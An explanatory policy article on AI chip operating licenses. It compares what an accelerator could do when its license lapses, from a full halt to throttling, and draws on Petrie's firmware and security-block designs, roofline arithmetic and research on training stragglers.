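# What AI Chips Should Still Do When Their Operating License Lapses

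## What a lapsed license triggers on the chip

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital message that allows one chip a set amount of use. The chip tracks its use, and once the allowance runs out, its owner has to load a new license. Several groups of researchers have proposed such licenses as a way for governments to keep some control over the chips that train the most capable AI systems, even years after the maker has sold them. The proposals mostly don't specify what the chip should do when its license lapses and no new one arrives. It could stop working entirely, run slowly, run finished models but train no new ones, lose its links to other chips, or carry on as before while a regulator gets a report of the lapse.

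### The chips and their work

The chips are accelerators, which are data-center processors designed for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are one example. The same accelerators handle both training and inference. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures how far off the outputs are, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. In inference, the computer uses the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer a question or write a program.

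Frontier training, the training of models at or near the highest capability of the day, takes far more than one chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, an accelerator from 2022, as a typical scale. Chips in such a cluster exchange data through the interconnect, which is the fast links within a server and the network between servers. In synchronous training, the usual method, every chip computes its share of a step, and the next step begins only after all the chips have pooled their results. The slowest chip therefore sets the pace, and one stopped chip can hold up the rest.

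Hardware fails often at this scale, so operators regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the rest of the job's state from which the run can resume. A sudden stop then loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. But each license covers one chip, while the job runs on thousands, so a single lapse can affect work well beyond that chip.

### License, meter and restriction

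In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, divided a licensing mechanism into three parts: the license itself, a meter that tracks use, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when no valid license is present. O'Gara and colleagues restate this division. "Throttling action" also covers a complete stop, so "restriction" is a less misleading term.

A provider, such as a regulator, signs the operating license with a private cryptographic key. The chip detects forgeries by checking the signature against a matching public key, stored in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. To stop an owner from using a genuine license twice, each one carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the latest it has used. Each license also carries a device number that ties it to one chip, so that nobody can copy it to others. The operating license is unrelated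 to an export license, which is a government's permission to ship the chip abroad and which the chip never reads.

The chip does not need a permanent connection to the provider, which is why researchers call the approach "offline licensing". In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, chips check in either digitally or through a manual procedure. A regulator therefore restricts a chip by withholding its next license rather than sending a command. The chip restricts itself when the meter runs down.

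The meter can count many things. O'Gara and colleagues, adapting the RAND work, list the candidates together with the kind of work that each would track:

| Metered quantity | Work that it tracks |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication at high accuracy |
| Uses of the integer arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication at high speed |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights, intermediate results, batches of training data |
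| Data sent over the interconnect (such as NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs) | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data sent over PCIe (the link to the server's main processor) | Saving of checkpoints, training over several chips, loading of data |
| Energy in joules | How heavily the hardware is in use |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use |

Petrie, who has worked out the most detailed designs, prefers to meter licenses in clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count, hard to tamper with, and a good proxy for the number of operations in training. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up a license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles in a little under eight days (own arithmetic, with round numbers). Because cycles closely track running time, chips that receive equal licenses together will lapse at nearly the same moment. If the meter counted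 arithmetic operations instead, busier chips would lapse sooner. Smaller allowances let a regulator bring about a lapse sooner, but they require more frequent renewals and presumably cause more accidental lapses.

The H100 already does much of the counting, with counters for operations, memory accesses, interconnect traffic and power (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But these counters were meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so an owner with a motive to cheat might falsify them. A trustworthy meter needs to be somewhere more secure, such as the hardened security module that the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) outlined for all high-performance data-center AI chips.

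A designer can choose the restriction separately from the other two parts. For example, a chip might count clock cycles and lose only its interconnect when the license lapses. O'Gara and colleagues write that a chip with an expired license would "shut down or operate only at a reduced capacity". They add that the restriction could affect a single capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them, and could remove a capability or only reduce it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also leaves the choice open, giving "automatic shutdowns or severe slowdowns" as the two possibilities. The RAND scheme is more specific. By Ansari's account, its GPUs would fall back to 1% of their computing performance.

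Nvidia already limits performance when a software license is missing. It sells licenses for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical GPU. According to *Licensing*, a page of Nvidia's product documentation, a machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that had a license but loses contact with the license server keeps full capability for seven days by default. In both cases, full capability returns as soon as the machine has a valid license. The precedent is limited because Nvidia runs the scheme for its own revenue, in software, and only for virtual machines. But it shows a designer treating a probable network fault far more gently than a missing license, a distinction that a government scheme would also face.

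### Five possible restrictions

The options differ in what they leave the owner, and also in how much the chip has to know about itself and its surroundings:

| At lapse | What still works | What stops | What the chip must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Only the loading of a new license | All computing | That it has no valid license |
| Throttling | Every kind of job, slowly | Work at normal speed | That it has no valid license |
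| Inference-only mode | Running of trained models | Training, if the mode works as meant | Whether a job is training or inference |
| Cut or narrowed links | Work within one chip or a small group | Fast exchange of data with chips outside | Which chips are at the other end of its links |
| Full operation with a report | Everything | Nothing | That it has no valid license, and whether its report got through |

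A full halt and throttling require the fewest checks by the chip, because both depend only on the state of its own license. Throttling also requires a speed limit that the owner cannot remove.

Inference-only mode is a different kind of problem because none of the metered quantities listed is specific to training. Training and inference both use matrix multiplication, and interconnect traffic can come from a training run or from a large model that answers users from several chips at once. A chip would have to classify each job from a pattern of such signals, or else lose some function that training needs and inference can do without.

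To cut links selectively, a chip must recognize its neighbors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest cryptographic identities that chips check before they exchange data, or a "fixed set" of chips that can communicate at high bandwidth only with one another. If the chip is supposed to report a lapse, its owner can block the report by unplugging a cable, so the regulator would have to treat a missing report as a lapse too.

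### What the restriction is for

Which option is best depends on why the license exists, and the proposals give different reasons.

One purpose of the restriction is to counter theft and diversion. O'Gara and colleagues consider chips exported to countries where someone may steal them or resell them to a buyer under export controls. That buyer will never get another license, so the chip will permanently be limited to what it can do after the lapse. A chip that still serves models at full speed would probably sell for a good price, so this purpose calls for a restriction that leaves the chip able to do very little.

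*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a firmware design with another aim, to prevent unregulated training of potentially dangerous frontier models. A restriction could in principle stop thousands of lapsed chips from working together on one training run while sparing nearly everything else, such as a chip running a customer-service model. This kind of restriction would also suit a general pause, in which a regulator withholds every renewal because of some new danger. The owners may have broken no rule, and few people would want all the AI services on their chips to shut down along with the training. But the restriction has to actually prevent the training. Whether slow links and low speeds can do that is an empirical question, and they may fall short.

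A license can also be used to pressure a chip's owner to comply with rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting the authority grant or refuse renewals according to "current risk levels, legal status, or compliance with AI safety protocols". The owner in this case is a known company that wants to stay in business. The restriction has to be worse for the company than complying, and it has to end promptly once the company complies. Permanent damage would defeat the purpose. A penalty that falls mainly on the company's customers would too, because they can do little about an overdue safety report.

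A single chip can serve these aims at once. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that licensing might let manufacturers sell chips that export rules would otherwise bar, and such a sale would presumably have to satisfy an export authority worried about both diversion and frontier training. The chip can detect only that its allowance is gone, not whether the cause is a thief or a careless administrator. A designer who wants to treat owners differently therefore has to write that into the license terms beforehand, for example by giving a trusted company a longer grace period.

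### Where matters stand

No accelerator on sale is publicly known to carry an operating license under a government's control. Current and proposed measures instead track where chips are, which resembles the reporting option without the license. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply. The tool is a light program on the customer's server and has no remote off-switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. The Chip Security Act, pending in Congress, would also require chipmakers to track location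 and report suspected diversion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

How far the stricter options are from working hardware is the subject of Ansari's paper. It sorts 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale:

- "currently deployable": a working prototype or a production system exists
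- "near-term": engineering work remains, but no fundamental research
- "requires R&D": the idea is technically plausible and lacks a working prototype
- "speculative": there is a concept without a clear path to building it

Every version of the license needs a meter, and Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D". Hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing get the same rating. Limits on chip-to-chip networking are "speculative" if the chip enforces them, but "near-term" if they are limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip. Ansari has no separate entry for inference-only mode. The closest is workload classification, which Ansari considers deployable today among cooperative cloud customers, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their jobs. Reporting could build on remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement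 about its own state. Ansari rates this "near-term" where it extends existing commercial security features and "requires R&D" where it must withstand a hostile government.

The sources give different estimates of how long the mechanism would take to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years for enough chips in use to have it. Petrie argues in the firmware paper that existing chips could support a minimal version within a year if they have three fairly common security features. The more tamper-resistant silicon design in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would need years to reach production and displace older chips. These estimates conflict less than they appear to because they are for different levels of security, and a firmware license that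 deters a commercial customer may not hold against a state with a laboratory.

Ansari based the ratings on published proposals and took the more cautious view where sources differed. The ratings are too coarse to settle the choice between a halt and a slowdown, because the entry on hardware off-switches covers both Petrie's design, in which the chip stops working, and RAND's fallback to 1%. The entry on remote disablement also covers both chips that degrade and chips that stop. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, since many states will refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government can disable, and lowers its rating to "speculative" for that reason. The taxonomy does not cover whether those states would accept a chip that only slows down.

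## The case for a full halt

In the most detailed designs for operating licenses, a chip stops computing altogether when its license lapses. James Petrie has published two of these designs, one for a chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) and one for its circuits. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, describes the same restriction in less detail. A security module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware and software and, "where applicable", a current operating license. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. Regulators could require the license only on some chips, such as exports to countries where diversion is likely.

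Devices that won't start without valid firmware are already common. Secure Boot, a standard feature of personal computers, checks the signature on a machine's firmware and prevents the machine from starting if the signature is wrong. O'Gara and colleagues call this an extreme form of throttling already in use. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems, which helps deter theft. But a license has to stop a chip that is already running, which is harder than a check at startup.

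### A license check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out to find the simplest mechanism that existing chips could support. The goal was "to either enable or disable chips, not provide fine-grained usage controls", which is one reason the design meters clock cycles and nothing else. Once Secure Boot has approved the firmware, the chip runs through a loop:

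1. The chip searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license with a valid signature, the right device number and an unused serial number. The allowance also has to be reasonable (not negative, for instance). The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner cannot swap the key without breaking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. If the chip finds no such license, it sends an error message asking for more. It completes no computations until a valid license arrives.
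3. If the chip finds one, it records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to its meter. The owner can then run any job at full speed.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The halt in step 4 can be very short. If another license is stored in memory, the chip loads it and resumes, which is why Petrie recommends storing several. The chip stays halted only if no licenses are left in memory.

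Petrie's example license covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, slightly faster than in the earlier estimate, a chip running continuously would use them up in 6.8 days, by our calculation. An owner could make the license last longer by slowing the clock, but the chip would still run the same number of cycles.

The size of the license matters because the chip needs somewhere to record the licenses it has used. If an owner could restore an earlier version of that record, one license would last forever. Petrie therefore suggests using spare eFuses, which are tiny on-chip fuses that a chip can blow once and never reset. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. The table shows how many licenses a chip would use if it ran continuously for five years at 1.7 billion cycles a second (own arithmetic):

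| Cycles per license | Running time | Licenses in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 16 hours | About 2,700 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.8 days | About 270 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 68 days | About 27 |

If each license uses one fuse, the smallest size is not feasible and the middle one works only on a chip with hundreds of spare fuses. A chip that ran out of fuses could not record another license, so it would presumably halt for good, however well its owner had behaved. Petrie's solution is to issue larger licenses less often, but this delays a halt. With licenses of 10<sup>16</sup> cycles, a regulator who decided to halt a chip might have to wait more than two months.

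Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. The halt itself is a weak point in the firmware, because an attacker might find a way to run jobs that avoid the comparison between meter and allowance, or might disable the halting mechanism. Petrie suggests addressing the first problem by tying the check to operations that happen often and are hard to turn off, but says only that defenses against the second will depend on the implementation. One physical attack could therefore defeat the whole restriction on a chip, although repeating the attack on thousands of chips might be expensive.

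### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie responds to this weakness with a later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, that spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block has its own allowance and controls a small function that the chip needs to work. One block might perform additions, and another might send a packet of data left or right depending on the first bit of its address.

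A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner sends the nonce to the authorizer, such as a regulator, which signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then raises its allowance. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops performing its function.

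Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. A compact circuit for this takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, while the random number generator needs only about 70. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or about 0.5% of the chip's area by Petrie's estimate. The larger burden is probably the design work of fitting the blocks into the chip's physical layout without slowing critical paths.

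The blocks stop by default because a regulator may be unable to reach a chip. Petrie points out that no signal can reliably switch off a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler would arrange these conditions to block any "stop" message and keep computing. If the chip instead needs a "continue" message to keep running, blocking communication leads to a halt.

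The main attacker Petrie imagines is a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. It would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the functions they control. The most advanced chips have features too small for the most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. The designer can also put a block's security transistors right next to the transistors that do its useful work, so that a clumsy edit breaks both. Ansari agrees that the redundancy is the design's strength but sees a weakness in leaving the blocks exposed all over the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Nobody has built a prototype that could show whether the strength or the weakness matters more.

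### Why stop everything?

The main advantage of a full halt is that the chip doesn't have to detect what its owner is doing. Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put into some graphics cards in 2021, because those had to distinguish mining from other work. An owner can't get around a full halt by disguising a training run as a chatbot, since a chip with a lapsed license wouldn't run a chatbot either. A full halt would also still work if somebody invented a training method that needs less communication between chips.

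Under a full halt, the regulator still has to judge what the chips are for, in place of the chip itself, when deciding whether to issue the next license. Petrie suggests that an application could ask about the owner, the purpose and the location. An owner who gives false answers might get a license and could then use the chip for anything until the license expires. Milder restrictions have the same weakness, since they too take effect only when a license lapses. But under a full halt the regulator's decision is all or nothing for each chip, so a mistake in either direction is more serious.

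A full halt also leaves a thief with very little usable computing power. Under RAND's fallback to 1% of normal performance, a hundred stolen chips could still do roughly the work of one, whereas a full halt would stop them entirely once their allowances ran out. A smuggler who diverts chips with forged paperwork would have to keep up the fraud for years, applying for licenses under false pretenses and risking discovery at every renewal. Petrie notes that a regulator could stop issuing licenses after a random inspection found the chips missing.

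How quickly a stolen chip becomes useless depends on the design. The firmware version stores spare licenses in the chip's own memory, where they survive a loss of power. A thief who took a chip with ten unused licenses of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each could run it for another 68 days (own arithmetic). With the security blocks, a stolen chip would be useless from the moment the thief switched it on, because the blocks lose their whole allowance when the chip is unplugged and an old license won't match their new nonces.

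The rule is also easy to state and test. A chip without a valid license computes nothing, so an inspector could run a range of programs on one and expect all of them to fail. If even one finished, something would be wrong, and nobody would need to argue about how slow is slow enough or which jobs count as training. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the chip is secure, because an attacker might write an unusual program that uses only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path.

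Simplicity also helps regulators. Petrie intends the firmware and hardware versions to use identically structured licenses and the same approval process, so a government could start with the weaker firmware version on existing chips and later switch to the stronger hardware version without rewriting the rule or retraining the officials who apply it. That would be harder if the restriction's limits depended on the details of each chip generation.

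### Lapses that nobody intended

Honest owners will sometimes run out of allowance too, and a full halt is the harshest outcome for them. In the firmware design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current license. If power losses come at random moments, the average loss is half a license, or about 3.4 days in Petrie's example (own arithmetic). The owner can load the next license and continue, but each restart uses up a license and perhaps a fuse. Saving the remaining allowance would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot alter. Otherwise the owner could copy the meter's reading when it was full and restore it whenever it ran low.

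Restarts are a more serious problem for the security blocks. All of them begin at zero, and their nonces are random, so nobody can prepare licenses in advance and every restart needs a new exchange with the authorizer. If a storm cut a data center's power and network connection, the chips would stay halted after the power came back, until someone carried their nonces out and brought licenses in.

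Petrie does plan for network failures. A license could be valid for days, long enough for the owner to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. This works well for chips that stay on but doesn't help chips that have restarted, because they have already lost their allowance. Petrie also describes a variant in which each block forms its nonce from a fixed identity number and a counter. An authorizer could presumably predict those nonces and sign licenses ahead of time, which would solve the restart problem. But it would also make stockpiling possible again, and so bring back the thief's 68 days.

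Licenses can also lapse by accident because so many messages must be delivered. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need two billion licenses a day (own arithmetic). Computers can handle that many signatures, but the system would have to deliver them to the right blocks every day for years. O'Gara and colleagues list verification across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem even for schemes with one license per chip.

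Security blocks on the same chip might use up their allowances at different times. Petrie doesn't discuss this possibility, so what follows is analysis rather than a finding from the paper. Each block counts its own operations, and a block that performs additions will probably be used at a different rate from one that routes data, so equal allowances would not run out together. Some of Petrie's security measures could widen the gap. Blocks would perform critical checks at random times to hinder synchronized attacks, a suspected attack could reset a single block's allowance, and one of the alternative block types would use monthly licenses alongside the daily ones.

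The consequences depend on how a block fails. If an exhausted block passes nothing on, the chip probably freezes, and the owner loses the work since the last checkpoint. If the block passes on wrong values while its neighbors continue, the chip may produce wrong results before it stops. In synchronous training, the other chips would combine those results with their own, and the next checkpoint could preserve the damage. Petrie writes that a broken part anywhere on the chip would make the overall computation faulty, and counts this as a strength because it defeats attackers who disable only some of the blocks. Ansari describes exhausted blocks as introducing faults that make the chip non-functional. Neither distinguishes between a chip that stops cleanly and one that corrupts results first.

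This problem looks fixable because the design already includes a small controller on the chip to collect nonces and distribute licenses. The same controller could track the lowest allowance on the chip and stop all work cleanly before any block reached zero. It wouldn't need special protection, because an owner who disabled it would get only the corrupted results that blocks produce when they reach zero. But somebody would have to add and test this feature, since an honest customer would have good reason to refuse a chip that might silently spoil a month of training.

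The most extreme accident would be the loss of the signing keys. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled, and proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Someone who stole the keys could instead issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each one.

Ansari mentions proposals that would require several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip. Under a full halt, a license that needs several signatures would instead require the countries to agree to keep the chip running. Under a two-thirds rule, any group of more than a third could stop every chip by declining to sign. That might suit a treaty whose members want to be able to stop the chips easily. It would be less attractive to a country that depends on the chips and expects to be outvoted.

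### Work that should continue

Even a perfectly reliable halt stops work that nobody wanted to stop, though less of it than cutting the power would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging an entire data center in an emergency and warns that this would harm any important non-AI computing in the same building. A license halt leaves the ordinary processors, storage and network running, but a full halt stops all work on the accelerators, which may include answering a hospital's queries or simulating the climate.

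Defenders of the halt can reply that each license belongs to one chip, so during a general pause the regulator could keep renewing licenses for a hospital's supplier while letting those for training clusters run out. Spare licenses would give other owners time to move essential services elsewhere. To keep those spares from undermining the pause, Petrie suggests requiring owners to prove, with a signed statement from the chip, that they have used their old licenses before they get new ones. The regulator could then set the reserve at, say, four weeks and know that every chip without an exemption would stop about four weeks after the last renewal if it ran continuously.

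Exemptions from the halt are hard to limit to one purpose. A license in either of Petrie's designs unlocks the whole chip, so an owner who got one for medical queries could use it for training. This would hardly matter if only a few chips were exempt, because frontier training needs so many. But AI companies serve the public from very large numbers of accelerators, and a regulator who wanted to keep those services running would have to leave so many chips licensed that they could be used for a large training run. Petrie suggests that future security blocks might accept licenses for particular model weights or approved workloads only. That would solve the problem, but the chip would then have to identify what it was running, and the full halt would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

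## The case for slower operation

A regulator who halts chips has to decide which services deserve an exemption, and each exemption unlocks a whole chip for any purpose. Throttling leaves that decision to the owner, because a lapsed chip still runs every kind of job, only more slowly. A cloud company with 10,000 lapsed chips at 10% of normal speed would have about as much computing power as 1,000 licensed ones (own arithmetic). The company could keep answering a hospital's queries and turn away requests for party invitations, without the regulator needing to know about the hospital.

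Mistakes would also do less harm. If a clerical error delays a renewal by two days, a chip limited to half speed loses one day of work, while a halted chip loses two (own arithmetic). This advantage shrinks as the speed cap gets stricter, and a chip slowed to RAND's 1% loses almost as much work as a halted one.

The third argument is that a regulator can increase pressure in steps. If a full halt were the only penalty, few regulators would impose it on a company with millions of customers over a late safety report. A 20% slowdown is a more believable threat, and the regulator can slow the chips further if the company still doesn't comply.

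### A schedule already in use

Nvidia's virtual GPU software already degrades in steps. The case described earlier, in which computing performance drops to an idle level after 20 minutes, applies to the product for AI and similar work. For virtual desktops and workstations, Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* sets out a more gradual schedule in its edition for version 16:

- After 20 minutes at full capability, the software caps the display at 15 frames per second. It also slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its GPUs, which most AI software on these chips relies on.
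- After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The software also limits how much of the GPU's resources the machine can claim, so some programs fail or run incorrectly.

A later edition of the guide keeps the 20-minute and 24-hour steps. The last step effectively halts AI work on such a machine. It can also cause crashes. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes one in a program that tries to use CUDA on a machine where the missing license has disabled it. Nvidia lists the problem as "Not an NVIDIA bug." Slowing a function is safer in this respect than removing it, because programmers tend to assume that the function will be there.

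An operating license could use a similar schedule over several weeks. A chip whose license had lapsed might run at 75% speed for a week, 50% for a second week and 25% for a third, and then halt. In those three weeks it would do as much computing as in 10.5 days at full speed. A 10.5-day grace period at full speed would allow the same amount of computing, but the owner might not notice the lapse until the grace period ended. With the schedule, the chip would slow down on the first day.

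A milder restriction isn't necessarily easier to pass into law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that postpones "more invasive" measures, including performance throttling, until after a feasibility study.

### Ways to slow a chip

A designer has several levers, and they don't all slow the same work:

- **Clock cap.** The chip runs fewer cycles per second, which slows its arithmetic in proportion. Memory usually has its own clock, so a job that spends most of its time waiting for memory slows down less.
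- **Power cap.** The chip lowers its clock until its power draw is below a set number of watts. Halving the power usually costs less than half the speed, because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. A job that draws little power might never reach the cap.
- **Duty cycling.** The chip works at full speed for part of each interval and idles for the rest. This slows every job by about the same proportion.
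- **Disabled matrix units or number formats.** Recent accelerators have special units that multiply matrices many times faster than their general arithmetic units can. A lapsed chip could lose these units, or only the ability to use them with short, fast number formats such as 8-bit numbers.
- **Memory-bandwidth limit.** The chip moves fewer bytes per second between its memory and its arithmetic units.

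Locking hardware functions behind a license has a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have.

Duty cycling might need only the hardware for a full halt. In Petrie's firmware design, a license for 10<sup>14</sup> clock cycles lasts about 16 hours. A regulator who issued one such license a week would let the chip run for roughly 10% of the time (own arithmetic). The owner could choose the hours, so thousands of chips could still work together at full speed for 16 hours each week. But this version doesn't help with accidental lapses, because the chip still halts if the weekly license fails to arrive.

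### Arithmetic or memory

To predict which jobs a lever will slow, engineers use the roofline model. It treats a chip as having two speed limits: its peak arithmetic speed *P*, in operations per second, and its memory bandwidth *B*, in bytes per second. Each job has an arithmetic intensity *I*, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The highest speed the job can reach is the lower of two numbers:

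speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

When the intensity *I* is below *P*/*B*, the arithmetic units have to wait for data, so extra arithmetic speed would be useless. Above that point, data arrives faster than the chip can use it.

An imaginary chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and move 4 trillion bytes a second has its changeover at 250 operations per byte. Suppose it runs a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In a simplified account, the chip must read every weight from memory for each new token and use each weight in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight takes up two bytes, the intensity is one operation per byte, so the chip uses only 0.4% of its arithmetic speed.

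Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. With 10 users, the intensity rises to 10. Prompt processing, when the model reads the user's question, has a much higher intensity because the chip can handle all the question's tokens together. Training also handles thousands of tokens together.

The table shows what happens to four jobs on the imaginary chip when a restriction cuts either its arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth to 10% of normal. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second (own arithmetic):

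| Job | Intensity | Normal speed | With the arithmetic cap | With the memory cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers for 10 users | 10 | 40 | 40 (no loss) | 4 (10% of normal) |
| Writing answers for 100 users | 100 | 400 | 100 (25% of normal) | 40 (10% of normal) |
| Processing a 2,000-token prompt | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10% of normal) | 800 (80% of normal) |
| Training on 5,000 tokens at a time | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10% of normal) | 1,000 (no loss) |

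These figures count only reading the weights. Real jobs also move intermediate results, and training also updates the weights, so a severe memory cap would slow training more than the last row suggests. Even so, an arithmetic cap should still mainly slow training and prompt processing, and a memory cap should mainly slow writing answers.

A memory cap alone is a poor choice for a regulator worried about frontier training, because it would frustrate chatbot users while doing much less to slow the training run. An arithmetic cap comes closer to the goal of an inference-only mode, and the chip doesn't have to detect what job it is running. But someone who asked a question about a long document would wait up to ten times as long for the first word of the answer, and a busy service could handle fewer users per chip. The cap would also miss some training, because reinforcement learning includes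 a lot of ordinary text generation.

Nvidia's H20 chip has this kind of imbalance. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits on arithmetic speed. It has a small fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth is at least as high. By the roofline model, it should be far slower than an H100 at training and at processing prompts, but about as fast at writing answers for a small number of users.

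For the same reason, an arithmetic cap is a weak defense against theft. A thief who ran a chatbot on stolen chips could keep much of their value by serving fewer users per chip. Duty cycling would be a better defense because it slows every type of job. Capping arithmetic and memory together would have much the same effect.

The H20 also differs from a throttled H100 in that its limits are permanent. An H100 with a lapsed license would still contain all its fast hardware, so its owner would have a strong reason to look for ways to bypass the cap. O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers still need to study how owners could bypass throttling on current chips and how designers could resist such attacks.

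### One slow chip in a large job

The claim that mistakes do less harm is most convincing for a chip that works alone. In synchronous training, one throttled chip can slow thousands of licensed ones. Suppose each step of a job takes eight seconds of computing and two seconds of communication. If one chip out of 10,000 drops to 10% of its speed, its computing takes 80 seconds, so the step takes 82 seconds instead of 10 and the whole job runs at about 12% of its normal speed (own arithmetic).

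The delay spreads because a large job divides its work in several ways at once, as *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) describes. Several chips share the arithmetic within each layer of the model. Groups of chips form a pipeline in which each stage handles a few layers, and several copies of the pipeline work on different data. One slow chip delays its stage, which leaves the rest of its pipeline idle, and all the other copies then have to wait to pool their results.

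Engineers call a worker that holds up the others a straggler. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, from January to May 2024. Each job used at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed, and found that stragglers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. In the worst cases, jobs wasted 45% of the resources allocated to them. Software that divided the work unevenly or paused to clean up memory was a more common cause than faulty servers, which were not a major one.

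Other studies also found large delays. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) reports that stragglers delayed training by 32% even when the GPUs were identical, and attributes this to uneven use of ordinary processors and bandwidth. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. In that study, 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had stragglers because some component had slowed down without failing, and the average delay was about 35%. None of these studies tested a deliberately slowed chip, but a throttled chip would hold up the others for the same reason.

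An accidental throttle might also be hard to find. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs whose operators repeatedly had to remove certain servers because training on them had slowed. A slowed component doesn't necessarily produce an error message, and the operators had no speed measurements for each training step, so they noticed the problem only when they compared sessions. If a chip had halted instead, the job would have stopped at once, and the operators could have replaced the chip with a spare. For a large training run, an accidental throttle could therefore be worse than an accidental halt.

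The remedy is for a chip with a lapsed license to report its state clearly to its owner. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool already does something similar for virtual GPUs by showing whether a machine has a license and when it expires. A chip with an operating license could also give a warning before the lapse and an error message afterward.

Once an owner knows which chips have lapsed, the straggler effect gives the regulator little extra leverage. If 1,000 chips in a cluster of 10,000 fall to 10% speed, the owner can remove them and keep about 90% of the original computing power (own arithmetic). The owner could also give the slow chips less work, or let the others continue without waiting for them. Lin and colleagues note that few companies use this last method, because it changes how training behaves and might make the model less accurate. If every chip lapses at the same time, there are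 no stragglers, and the whole cluster slows to the speed of the cap.

### How slow is slow enough?

An owner can make up for a cap with more time or more chips. At 80% speed, a 100-day training run would take 125 days, or the owner could finish on time with 25% more chips (own arithmetic, assuming the cap slows the whole job evenly and extra chips add their full speed). A company might accept the slowdown rather than follow a safety rule it considered expensive or intrusive. It might also recover some of the lost speed by fixing inefficiencies, given how many of ByteDance's jobs ran at least 10% slower than they could have.

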